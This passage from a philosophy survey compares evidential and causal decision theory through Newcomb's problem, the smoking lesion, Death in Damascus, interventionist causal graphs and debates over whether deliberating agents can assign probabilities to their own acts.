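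Skyrms took this to undermine the tickle defence. Eells and Jeffrey had assumed that the act would no longer be evidence about the factor by the end of deliberation. In this model, deliberation can end before that happens, with just enough correlation left to offset the extra $1,000. The agent then regards the two acts as equally good, whereas CDT forbids one-boxing.

Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which drives her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of her preferences among outcomes, so Eells had in effect devised a new decision theory. He also finds it unclear why urgency should lead her to take two boxes instead of one.

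### Huttegger's amendment

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for the probability of the act but drops the assumption about the gap. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to treat the end of deliberation as the point where the agent is certain what she will do, since she might learn all there is to learn about her attitudes and still be undecided. So he lets the gap shrink as deliberation goes on, regardless of how sure she is of her choice, and once the gap has closed it stays closed.

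He specifies only the directions of these changes, so the speeds in this example are assumed. Suppose that in each round the agent halves the gap and moves her probability of two-boxing a fifth of the way towards 1 if two-boxing is ahead, or towards 0 if one-boxing is ahead. She begins undecided, with the same 90 and 10 per cent as before.

| Round | Million, if one box | Million, if both | Score of one box | Score of both | Probability of two-boxing |
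|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 900,000 | 101,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 700,000 | 301,000 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 600,000 | 401,000 | 32% |
| 5 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 512,500 | 488,500 | 16% |
| 9 | 50.08% | 49.92% | 500,781 | 500,219 | 7% |
| 10 | 50.04% | 49.96% | 500,391 | 500,609 | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 | 90% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 | 99% |

For ten rounds she moves towards one-boxing, as Skyrms's agent does. Between rounds 9 and 10 the gap falls below 0.001, and she starts moving towards two-boxing. Skyrms's agent would have stopped when the two acts tied, because that agent's gap can change only when her probability of two-boxing changes. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational person to stop deliberating just because two acts are tied. As long as the acts are correlated with the state, she may have more to learn, and if the gap narrows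 any further, two-boxing scores higher.

The final figures in the table look odd because the agent gives even odds that the million is in the opaque box, even though she began by trusting the predictor and is now almost certain that she will take both boxes. The even odds result from making the two conditional probabilities add up to 1 throughout, as Huttegger does in his simpler model. When he lets them vary separately, the agent still ends up two-boxing, but her final opinion about the million depends on further assumptions. Under one natural choice of those assumptions, she becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

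The agent in the table also allowed from the start that the predictor might be wrong, which matters because of another argument in Skyrms's 1990 paper. In his example, a benevolent demon has forecast which of two acts an agent will choose. If the forecast is right, she gets 1 for the first act and 2 for the second; otherwise she gets nothing. She is certain that the forecast is right, and 90 per cent confident that she will choose the first act. EDT scores the acts at 1 and 2 for as long as she deliberates. If she settles on the first, CDT scores them at 1 and 0, so the theories still disagree. To make them agree, she would have to give some credence to a wrong forecast, which she had put at zero, and a clever bettor can exploit anyone who raises a probability from zero. Skyrms concluded that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation makes the theories agree from every starting point.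 He allowed that a defender of EDT might refuse to count such starting points as rational. Huttegger likewise notes that, under many rules of deliberation, an agent who starts with extreme probabilities never leaves them.

Huttegger claims only that EDT and CDT agree more often than philosophers had thought. He does not say that the gap must close, and it doesn't always. The two theories can also agree before it closes completely. In Newcomb's problem, the gap has to fall below a tenth of a percentage point. In the running example, the smoker's choice initially shifts her credence in the gene by about 53 points, and EDT permits smoking once that gap is below about 22 points. If the gap stopped shrinking between those two thresholds, the same kind of deliberation would bring EDT into line with CDT about smoking but not about the boxes.

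### Death in Damascus

Khan tested the amendment on a problem where CDT itself has trouble reaching a decision. In the problem, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where he will look for her, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

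| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT without any deliberation scores staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9. Tereza will probably die either way, so she may as well spare herself the journey. Under CDT, neither act is ratifiable, because once she has decided to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and would rather flee, and once she has decided to flee, she would rather stay.

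Causal decision theorists who model deliberation give Tereza a way to stop wavering. As she leans towards fleeing, she thinks it more likely that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying more attractive. She settles when she thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that Death will be in Aleppo, because the two acts then look equally good. Following the philosopher James Joyce's version of this model, Khan gives her final probability of fleeing as 0.474. With these payoffs and a Death who is right 99 per cent of the time, the figure should be closer to 0.449, but Khan's argument does not depend on the exact number. If Tereza can use a chance device that selects fleeing with the probability at which the acts tie, doing so is her only ratifiable option.

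Khan asked whether an evidential deliberator of Huttegger's kind would end up in the same place. Let x be Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y her credence that he is there if she flees. Staying then scores 10x, and fleeing scores 9(1 − y) − y, or 9 − 10y. The scores are equal when

x + y = 0.9

In a three-dimensional diagram with x, y and the probability of fleeing as its axes, the points that satisfy this equation form a flat surface, which Khan calls the plane of indifference. On one side of it Tereza moves towards staying and on the other towards fleeing. Newcomb's problem has such a plane too, but there it is the difference between the two conditional probabilities that matters:

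P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) = 0.001

Huttegger's process brings the two conditional probabilities together, so their difference always goes to zero. In Newcomb's problem, the difference must drop below 0.001 at some point, whichever probability moves more. Their sum, however, has no fixed limit. If x and y approach each other at the same speed, which Khan calls the shortest path, the sum never changes and Tereza stays on the side of the plane where she began.

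If Death is 99 per cent reliable, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is above 0.9, so she becomes certain that she will stay. The two credences meet at 0.5, where staying scores 5 and fleeing 4. If she instead trusts Death's forecasts less when people flee, and y starts at 0.79, the sum is 0.8. The credences then meet at 0.4, where fleeing scores 5 and staying 4, and she becomes certain that she will flee. If the credences move at different speeds, her starting point doesn't determine which option she settles on. From 0.01 and 0.99 they might meet at 0.3, where fleeing scores 6 and staying 3.

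None of these agents ends up with the causal deliberator's mixture. On the shortest path, Tereza finishes with a 0.474 probability of fleeing only if she starts with that probability and her credences already add up to 0.9, in which case deliberation has not changed her choice. On any other path, the two processes must run at the right relative speeds for x and y to meet at 0.45 exactly when her probability of fleeing is 0.474. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced, which seems right.

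Part of the mismatch, though, comes from what the two deliberators hold fixed. The causal deliberator keeps treating Death's forecasts as 99 per cent reliable while she thinks, so each change of mind gives her a reason to change back. The evidential deliberator gradually stops treating her choice as a sign of where Death is, so her instability disappears. A causal deliberator who let the correlation fade in the same way would also reach a firm decision. Khan's result shows that EDT with a fading correlation does not match CDT with a fixed one, but it doesn't show which agent has treated the correlation correctly.

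### What entitles the agent to let the correlation fade

In the table for Newcomb's problem, the agent halved the gap in every round, but the example did not include what she had learned. Huttegger justifies the shrinking gap by arguing that deliberation informs her about her own credences and desires. If her choice depends only on these and a decision rule that she accepts, then the better she knows her credences and desires, the less she can learn from the act. He describes such an agent as acting with integrity.

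Huttegger accepts that an agent may reasonably doubt that this is true of her. She may think that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could find out by reflection. Her deliberation may also repeat itself without teaching her anything. In either case she isn't entitled to let the correlation fade completely, and if enough of it remains, she should still take one box according to EDT. He regards her as divided, because she weighs her reasons like any agent but also watches herself, as an observer would, for signs of what is really motivating her.

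Huttegger answers Lewis's objection about people who don't know their own minds by arguing that CDT also makes heavy demands, since it requires credences about everything causally relevant. He adds that philosophers should compare the two theories at their best. He also borrows Stalnaker's point that people can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs, so an agent may have access to her attitudes without being able to report them.

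This reply deals with the objection that self-knowledge is too much to ask. Huttegger explains how an agent could come to know her attitudes by deliberating, and why she need not get stuck on the way. But the reply does not help an agent who already knows her attitudes and thinks that something else also affects her choice. She can treat her act as independent of the hidden factor only if her attitudes screen it off from that factor, which is close to what Eells assumed. Whether the gene affects her act only through those attitudes, or the predictor relies only on them, is a fact about the case that she can't establish just by deliberating longer.

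Jeffrey eventually became more sceptical. In *Decision* he considered a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis and puts her probability of having the bad gene at 30 per cent. She thinks that people with the gene have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 per cent chance of cancer, compared with 50 and 1 per cent for everyone else. EDT scores quitting higher by 1.8. If she were certain that she had the gene, continuing would score higher by 4.2, and if she were certain that she did not, by 4.96. But Jeffrey held that she would become certain through factual information about her genes, which making a decision does not supply. When she tries to make up her mind, he wrote, she is mostly "trying to discover how it is already made up". He concluded that neither quitting nor continuing is really an option for her, and that she has no decision left to make.

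## The choice as an intervention

Jeffrey's last smoker can only discover what she was already going to do. Suppose instead that her decision is a new event, caused neither by the gene nor by anything the gene affects. She could then treat it as uninformative about the gene even if she knew nothing about her cravings. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used this idea to argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT was misplaced. In their view, both sides can calculate with EDT's formula, but they disagree about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention, an action from outside the causal system that brings the act about. An intervention that makes her smoke may not be evidence of the gene, even though smoking is.

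Glymour and Meek, as quoted in Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), say that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making", not normative principles. Causal decision theorists think that an agent who decides is intervening, and evidential decision theorists think otherwise. Glymour and Meek took neither side, holding that the right advice depends on whether the agent's choice really is an intervention.

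### Cutting the arrow from the gene

Glymour had developed the necessary tools with two other students, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. A causal graph represents a situation as a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect, with no chain of arrows leading back to its own starting point. The graph for the smoking lesion is

smoking ← gene → cancer

The Causal Markov Condition connects the arrows with probabilities. Given its direct causes, a variable must be independent of everything in the graph that it does not affect. Smoking and cancer must therefore be independent given the gene, as they are in the running example. The condition applies only to graphs that include every common cause of their variables.

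It follows that two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a common cause, or they have a common effect that the agent already knows about. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* illustrates the last possibility with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Ordinarily, she can't infer anything about the food at one restaurant from the food at the other. But if she wakes up with food poisoning and learns that lunch was safe, she should suspect dinner.

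An intervention enters the graph as an extra cause of smoking:

intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

Nothing else in the graph causes the intervention, and it affects other things only through smoking. It can make the woman smoke, make her abstain, or leave her smoking to its usual causes. The intervention and the gene both affect whether she smokes, but she doesn't yet know whether she will, so the two are independent by the Causal Markov Condition. If the intervention determines whether she smokes, the gene no longer affects her smoking. One can therefore picture an intervention as deleting the arrow from the gene to smoking while leaving the other arrows in place.

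Controlled experiments work the same way. Schwarz's *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* describes a substance whose users get a certain disease less often, perhaps only because health-conscious people both take it and exercise. If experimenters pay volunteers to take the substance, taking it is no longer a sign that a person exercises.

If an intervention made all 1,000 people in the running example smoke, or made them all abstain, 300 of them would still carry the gene. So a woman who regards her choice as an intervention should keep her credence that she carries the gene at 30 per cent, whichever way she decides.

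| Event she supposes | Credence in the gene | Risk of cancer | EDT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 63% | 33.4% | −23.4 |
| She abstains | 10% | 9.4% | −9.4 |
| She intervenes to smoke | 30% | 18.5% | −8.5 |
| She intervenes to abstain | 30% | 18.5% | −18.5 |

EDT's formula produces all four scores, but the two for interventions are exactly the ones CDT gives to smoking and abstaining.

The tickle defence gives the same advice but requires the agent to know about her craving. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) places that craving on the path between the gene and smoking. Glymour and Meek's agent need not know about her craving, but the gene must not influence her choice.

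The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference. He writes P(cancer | do(smoke)) for the probability of cancer when something makes the woman smoke. In the running example,

P(gene | smoke) = 0.63

P(gene | do(smoke)) = P(gene) = 0.30

Pearl's rule for decisions is to choose the act x with the highest value of

Σ P(y | do(x)) × V(y)

where y runs over the outcomes and V(y) is the value of each. According to Stern's dissertation, Pearl thought it common sense that agents should see themselves as intervening. He avoided the name "causal decision theory" so as not to hint that any non-causal theory could guide decisions.

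Calculating P(gene | do(smoke)) requires a causal graph as well as the agent's credences, so it is not an ordinary conditional probability. Glymour and Meek instead condition on the intervention as an event. But Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that they treat this event as hypothetical, with a probability of zero. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the event conditioned on, so it gives no answer here. To keep EDT's formula, one has to give interventions a nonzero probability of actually happening.

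Treating one's own acts as interventions is sometimes clearly correct. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) discusses sequence models, programs trained to predict how a record continues. Suppose the records show experts opening one of two boxes, knowing which one holds a prize. An expert's choice is then good evidence about where the prize is. If the program picks a box itself and processes that pick as though an expert had made it, it will become confident about where the prize is without having received any information. Ortega and colleagues called such errors delusions and showed that treating the program's own outputs as interventions corrects them. This works because the location of the prize had no influence on the program's pick, whereas the smoker can't be sure that the gene has no influence on her choice.

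### Agents who are not exceptions

Newcomb's problem has the same kind of graph:

forecast ← brain state → choice

An intervention deletes the arrow into the choice. The participant's credence that the million is there is then the same whichever option she supposes she takes, so EDT's formula favours taking both boxes by $1,000.

Stern objects that a participant who sees herself as intervening must think the predictor can't predict her choice. But she knows it reliably predicts the choices of people in her position, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

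Suppose that participants who intervene are as likely to take one box as two. The forecast is independent of what they do, so the predictor will be wrong about half of them. Even if it is right about everyone else, it can be 95 per cent accurate overall only if at most 10 per cent of participants intervene. So she should be at least 90 per cent confident that she is not intervening.

The predictor could make mistakes even if no intervention on the choice were possible. Schwarz points out that it might err only because it has imperfect access to the agent's brain state, while that state fully determines her choice. No outside cause could then produce the choice, so nobody could intervene on it, though people would still deliberate and choose. He adds that an outside cause may be of no use to the agent. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles made her take one box, they would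 technically count as an intervention, but not as something she did.

Stern gives a reply on behalf of interventionists who favour taking both boxes. They can hold that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, meaning that none of the other factors under consideration causes it, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the participant may accept that she is probably not making a genuine choice, but she should set aside the possibility that she isn't and choose for the case in which she is.

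This reply is quite plausible for one version of the smoker's case. Suppose that 40 per cent of people intervene and have an even chance of smoking, whatever their genes. Among the other 60 per cent, all carriers of the gene smoke and all non-carriers abstain because of their genes. Then 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke, as in the running example. A woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to would still have a credence of 63 per cent that she carries the gene if she smokes, and 10 per cent if she abstains. But advice is useless to people whose genes determine whether they smoke, so it seems reasonable for her to consider only the group that intervenes. In that group, her chance of carrying the gene is 30 per cent whether or not she smokes, so she should smoke.

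However, the same statistics could arise without anybody intervening. Suppose the gene makes people like smoking more, and everyone thinks the matter over, with 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers deciding to smoke. These people respond to reasons, and good advice might change what they do, yet the reply implies that none of them has a genuine choice. A woman in this population wants to know what to do, given that the gene may be influencing her deliberation. The reply answers a different question, namely what she should do if the gene were not influencing it. A defender of EDT can accept that answer without changing their answer to her original question.

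In his dissertation, Stern took a similar view of a predictor that cannot be wrong. Such a predictor rules out every outside cause of the choice, so the participant can't see herself as intervening. But she doesn't know what the predictor has forecast, and Stern thought she still had a decision to make. He concluded that agents should sometimes regard themselves as intervening, sometimes as not intervening, and sometimes be unsure. Schwarz likewise observes that almost nobody thinks robots have a will free from prior causes, yet robots face decisions.

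### When the agent knows part of the outcome

Stern argues that even if every genuine choice is an intervention, EDT's formula can still differ from CDT's advice, because an agent may have evidence about something her choice will affect. He calls such choices exotic.

In his Birthweight Problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. She would find smoking a little unpleasant. But she knows that underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because smoking then offers an explanation of the low weight that is less dangerous than a genetic condition. (This part of the story is real. Among underweight babies, those with smoking mothers have the lower death rate.) The graph is

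smoking → birthweight ← genetic condition

Suppose that one baby in ten has the condition and that the condition always causes low weight. Of the other babies, 10 per cent are underweight if the mother abstains and 50 per cent if she smokes. Given the oracle's news, the woman's credence that her baby has the condition is 53 per cent if she intervenes to abstain and 18 per cent if she intervenes to smoke. EDT's formula therefore gives her a reason to take up smoking, although smoking can't change the baby's genes.

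Deleting the arrows into smoking does not help, because the correlation comes from a common effect she already knows about, as it did for Fiona. Stern borrows a starker example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random and break down its door. You see in an infallible crystal ball that your door will be down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, the probability that he will pick your house falls to about 1 in 1,000. But you would be hurting your foot just to get good news, because your kick does not affect which house he picks.

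Knowing a common effect of two causes does not mislead an agent who treats the choice as an intervention, provided the choice does not influence that effect. Stern imagines a planet where two genes each cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short and dislikes smoking. If he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that he is short because of the cancer gene. EDT's ordinary formula therefore gives him a reason to smoke. The reason disappears if he treats his choice as an intervention, because his choice is then no longer a sign of either gene.

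Treating a choice as an intervention can give good advice even when you already know one of the choice's effects. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that an oracle tells you yours will blacken. Intervening to smoke then gives you no further evidence that you will get cancer, so if you enjoy smoking, you may as well smoke. Stern credits this observation to Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* and finds the advice intuitively right, although on some versions of CDT you would still have a reason to abstain.

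For the troublesome cases, Stern first proposed that the agent should treat the news as the result of an intervention. The pregnant woman would suppose that some outside cause had made her baby underweight. That deletes both arrows into birthweight and returns her credence in the genetic condition to 10 per cent whatever she does. But the oracle told her only that the baby would be underweight, and for all she knows her own smoking will be the reason. Stern accepted that she should not actually believe in the outside cause, but he thought she could ignore the other possibilities while deliberating. His reason was that a genuine choice must be evidentially irrelevant to whatever the agent already takes as settled.

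### Uncertainty about the chances

A defender of Glymour and Meek might not worry about oracles. But Stern considers another gap in the proposal more serious, and it arises whenever an agent is unsure of the relevant probabilities. The Causal Markov Condition is plausible as a rule about objective chances, whereas EDT's formula uses credences.

In Stern's example, you are certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai have no causal connection. One forecaster puts the chance of each at 80 per cent, and another puts it at 40 per cent. Both treat the two events as independent, and you have no idea which forecaster is right, so your credence in bad air should be 60 per cent. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as likely to be right as the second, and your credence in bad air should rise to 67 per cent.

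Schwarz gives a case of this kind about smoking, in which an intervention raises the agent's credence in the outcome from 50 to 82 per cent. The same thing can happen with the figures from the running example. Suppose the smoker is certain that her choice will be an intervention, but two experts disagree about the chances.

| | Chance that she has the gene | Chance that she intervenes to smoke |
|---|---|---|
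| Pessimist | 50% | 80% |
| Optimist | 10% | 20% |

If she finds the experts equally credible, her credence in the gene is 30 per cent, as before. Both say her choice is independent of the gene. But if she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, the pessimist becomes 80 per cent likely to be right, and her credence in the gene rises to 42 per cent. If she supposes that she intervenes to abstain, her credence falls to 18 per cent. EDT then gives smoking −13.9 and abstaining −13.1, so it narrowly favours abstaining even though the gene has no influence on her choice.

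Stern says the example works equally well with rain and a European team winning the World Cup, in answer to the suspicion that any two correlated weather events must share some remote cause. He attributes another response to Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, which is that you should keep the forecasters' probabilities apart instead of averaging them. Stern agrees that this is sometimes reasonable, but sees nothing wrong with averaging when you have a definite opinion about how likely each forecaster is to be right. For example, if a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, it is surely permissible to be 75 per cent confident of heads.

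In his dissertation, Stern closed the gap by giving up EDT's formula. He combined interventions with Lewis's method of weighting each causal hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence in it:

Score of A = Σ P(K) × V(do(A), K)

K now ranges over causal hypotheses, each consisting of a graph and a set of chances. Smoking is better by 10 whether the pessimist or the optimist is right. Since the weights on the hypotheses no longer depend on the act, smoking is also better by 10 overall, with a value of −8.5 compared with −18.5 for not smoking.

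Schwarz objects that interventions are now redundant. A woman who uses Lewis's formula can treat "the gene is present" and "the gene is absent" as separate causal hypotheses. Smoking then has the higher expected utility even if she puts the ordinary act into the formula instead of an intervention. He concludes that causal graphs are useful for spelling out the hypotheses but that decision theory doesn't need interventions. That seems right, and it undercuts Glymour and Meek's original proposal. They wanted to show that evidential and causal decision theorists could share EDT's formula, but Stern gets CDT's advice here only by switching to CDT's formula.

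### Even chances before the choice

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep EDT's formula by adding a condition on what counts as a choice. According to Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance just before the agent decides. With two options, each must have a 50 per cent chance.

In the smoker's case, the pessimist and the optimist would then have to agree that she has a 50 per cent chance of intervening to smoke. Her choice could no longer favour either expert, so her credence in the gene would stay at 30 per cent. The general proof is short. Let each hypothesis i have weight αᵢ, treat the choice X as independent of some factor Y, and give X the same chance c. If Q is the agent's overall credence, then

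Q(X & Y) = Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) = c × Q(Y)

so Q(X | Y) = c, which is also her unconditional credence in X.

The proof works for any value of c, provided that c is the same on every hypothesis. Stern therefore considers a weaker condition, Chance Transparency, which requires the agent to be certain of the chances of her options but does not require those chances to be equal. If both experts put the smoker's chance of intervening to smoke at 80 per cent, her credence in the gene again stays at 30 per cent. Stern connects this condition with the idea that people know their own intentions without having to observe themselves.

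Chance Transparency doesn't help with the oracle, because a woman can be certain of her chances and still learn something correlated with her choice. Chance Indifference does help, but indirectly. On the figures for the Birthweight Problem, if the woman's chance of intervening to smoke is even before she consults the oracle, the news raises it to 74 per cent. (Unlike the chances in Lewis's work, Stern's take account of the agent's evidence, even when it concerns the future.) Her options are no longer equally likely, so she has no genuine choice if the baby's weight depends on what she is about to do. She should therefore consider only the possibility that the baby will be underweight for a reason independent of her choice, and in that case she has no reason to smoke.

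In his dissertation, Stern had been wary of saving Pearl's rule by narrowing what counts as a decision. He argued that an agent who was certain that nothing in the model determined her choice had good reason to think the choice was up to her. Chance Indifference requires much more than that certainty. Stern acknowledges that the condition may seem naive, since genes, upbringing or personality often dispose people towards one option before they choose. A woman who can't stand cigarettes will almost certainly refuse one, and it would be odd to conclude that she had no genuine choice because she decided so easily.

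The condition also conflicts with the facts of the smoking lesion. If everyone had an even chance of smoking, half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the gene. At least some of the people in the statistics must therefore have had uneven chances, and the smoker would need a reason to think she differs from them. Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true. He says that if it is naive and probably false, this could start a new argument against CDT's advice from within the interventionist approach.

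## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

Stern's last proposal restricted the objective chances of the smoker's options, but other philosophers leave those chances as they are. They accept that smoking is correlated with the gene, and that a doctor who sees the smoker light a cigarette has reason to think she carries it. But they deny that she can treat her own act as a sign of the gene while she is still deciding whether to smoke.

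The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in the 1920s that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, takes Ramsey to mean that agents treat their free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except the effects of those acts. The smoker's genes are not an effect of her smoking, so her credence that she has the gene should stay at 30 per cent whichever act she supposes.

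### Abstaining to avoid bad news

Price first defended this view in papers from 1986 and 1991. *Egan and Agents*, a later paper on EDT, discusses those papers in detail. Price's example has the same structure as the smoking lesion case. A bodily state that precedes migraines makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate itself is harmless. EDT still seems to imply that Coco, who loves chocolate, should refuse it.

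Price replied that Coco would be refusing for an unusual reason. Most people who refuse chocolate don't want any, which is a good sign that no migraine is coming. Coco wants it and would refuse only to avoid bad news. A rational agent should use all his evidence, including what he knows of his own reasons, so Coco needs to know how often people who refuse for that reason are about to have a migraine. Because he doesn't know this, Price concluded that he should leave the correlation out of his calculation and eat the chocolate, since he knows he will enjoy it.

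Price also appealed to freedom, arguing that if Coco regards himself as choosing, he must expect his decision to depend on his own beliefs and desires. Price held that introducing an agent in effect assumes "an independent causal history" for the act.

*Egan and Agents* accepts the point about Coco's reasons for refusing but objects that eating the chocolate would still be a sign of a coming migraine. If Coco eats it because he wants it, the coming migraine probably caused that desire. His decision can therefore depend on his desires and still be evidence of what caused them.

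In the smoker's case, this leaves her with a credence of 63 per cent that she has the gene if she smokes, and no definite credence that she has it if she abstains to avoid bad news. EDT would permit her to smoke as long as she put the second credence above about 41 per cent. A credence that high seems reasonable if people who badly want to smoke but abstain to avoid bad news are otherwise much like smokers. So Price's argument may well change EDT's advice, but it doesn't show that her choice is independent of the gene.

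Ignoring the correlation can also be dangerous. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul is considering pressing a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose he assigns 20 to killing the psychopaths and surviving, −100 to dying with them, and 0 to leaving the button alone. If he keeps his prior credence that he is a psychopath, which we can set at 10 per cent, pressing has an expected value of 8. If he uses the 90 per cent that pressing would indicate, the expected value is −88. *Egan and Agents* proposes that agents like Coco and Paul should use the same credence for both acts, but may choose its level partly by considering how bad it would be to be wrong. The level doesn't affect whether the smoker should smoke, because smoking is better by 10 with or without the gene. It does determine whether Paul should press the button,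 and a claim of independence doesn't tell him which level to use.

### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Price used the agent's standpoint to explain what causation is. On his account, B depends causally on A just in case an expert deliberator who was considering whether to bring about A would take

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

Price models his account on Lewis's account of objective chance, which explains chance by its role in guiding credence. He treats beliefs about causes as expert advice on the conditional credences that EDT needs. A woman who knows that the gene causes smoking, and not the reverse, already has that advice. If she abstains from smoking because smokers often carry the gene, she is applying a sound decision rule to a mistaken credence.

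To avoid simply defining the problem away, Price offers a test that both sides can apply, which is whether the correlation would persist if people's acts were assigned at random. If experimenters randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, nobody would expect the gene to be rarer among those who abstained, so Price says that a deliberating agent should ignore the correlation. But suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a seer whose forecasts are right even about people whom a random device assigns to one box or two. Those assigned to one box would still become rich, so Price recommends taking one box. Philosophers can then either say that the choice affects the contents of the box or admit that CDT has exceptions.

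He supports this with cases in which the agent has foreknowledge. A bet on heads pays $100 and a bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but someone with a reliable crystal ball tells you that it will land tails on 99 per cent of the occasions when you bet. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if you go by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you go by the crystal ball.

Lewis accepted that news of this kind should override known chances when an agent sets her credences. But if she may also decline to bet, the news concerns only what happens if she bets, and her unconditional credence in heads is still 50 per cent. Lewis's version of CDT uses unconditional credences, so it seems to recommend heads. Price finds it implausible that being able to turn down free money should change which bet is better. Lewis had set aside cases of foreknowledge, saying he had no firm views about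 them.

Price then lets tomorrow's coin toss determine whether the opaque box will contain the million, with a crystal ball that links tails to one-boxing and heads to two-boxing. He again recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist could agree with him about the bet and still take both boxes. Someone who wins by betting on tails would not have won more by betting on heads, but on the usual view, someone who finds the million after taking one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price rejects that last claim. Price and Liu (2018) point out in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* that CDT itself recommends one box if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million there.

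None of this explains why an ordinary smoker's credences should match those of someone whose act is random. Price's explanation is that an agent has a special authority over what she will do. The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares a decision to a promise, which becomes a fact when the speaker says "I promise". Price adds an argument adapted from Michael Dummett's work on backward causation. If an agent claims to know in advance something tied to her choice, she can choose in a way that proves the claim wrong. Price infers that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle have known beforehand.

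That inference is too strong. A carrier who has taken a blood test can refuse a cigarette just to defy expectations. This would refute the claim that all carriers smoke, but 80 per cent of them could still do so. A woman who has not taken the test has no result to defy. Even if she could break the pattern by learning about her genes, the pattern could still hold among people who don't know about theirs.

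Price admits that his argument doesn't cover a factor that the agent could never discover. He says that if a correlation with such a factor survived deliberation, it would also survive random choice, which is a special case of deliberation, and would then count as causal. But a correlation can hold among people who follow their desires without holding among people who decide by tossing a coin, as it would with a smoking gene that no test could detect.

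### Betting on one's own choice

Price's appeal to the agent's authority belongs to a wider debate over the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a person who is choosing isn't certain which option she will take. On the strong version, defended mainly by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, she has no probabilities at all for her options.

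The case against assigning probabilities to one's own acts assumes that the odds at which a person would bet reveal her credence. Someone who thinks a coin 75 per cent likely to land heads should be willing to pay up to 75 for a ticket worth 100 if it does, and up to 7.50 for a ticket worth 10. Spohn argued in 1977 that this doesn't hold for bets on one's own acts. Suppose the smoker prefers smoking to abstaining by 10 points. She would refuse a ticket that costs 15 and pays 20 if she abstains, because the net gain of 5 is too small to make up for the lost cigarette. If the ticket costs 150 and pays 200, the odds are the same but the net gain is 50, so she should buy it and abstain. No single betting rate describes her, because she cares about the gain and not the odds. Rabinowicz notes that this reasoning assumes she is certain she will do whatever is best.

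Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues differently. If the smoker can bet on her own smoking, she can choose both to buy the ticket and to smoke, so she would pay any price up to the full prize. If her betting rate is her credence, she is then certain that she will smoke. But an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so abstaining is no longer an option for her. The same would happen whenever she preferred one act. Only the best acts would count as available, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

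Rabinowicz objected that an agent's willingness to do two things together doesn't imply willingness to do one of them alone. If she has any doubt that she will smoke, she may be wary of the ticket. Levi answered that the combination is, by hypothesis, under her control. If it were not, she would be predicting her behaviour rather than deliberating about it. He added that he had never called probabilities for one's own options incoherent. He considered them a "useless epiphenomenon", since the agent can't use them to work out the value of her options.

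Both arguments show that a bet on one's own act is a poor measure of belief, because the bet is also a reason to act, but they don't show that the agent has no belief about the act. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the betting argument and others based on agency and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical uses for credences about one's options. According to Vavova's reply, Hájek also thinks that the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and has absurd consequences.

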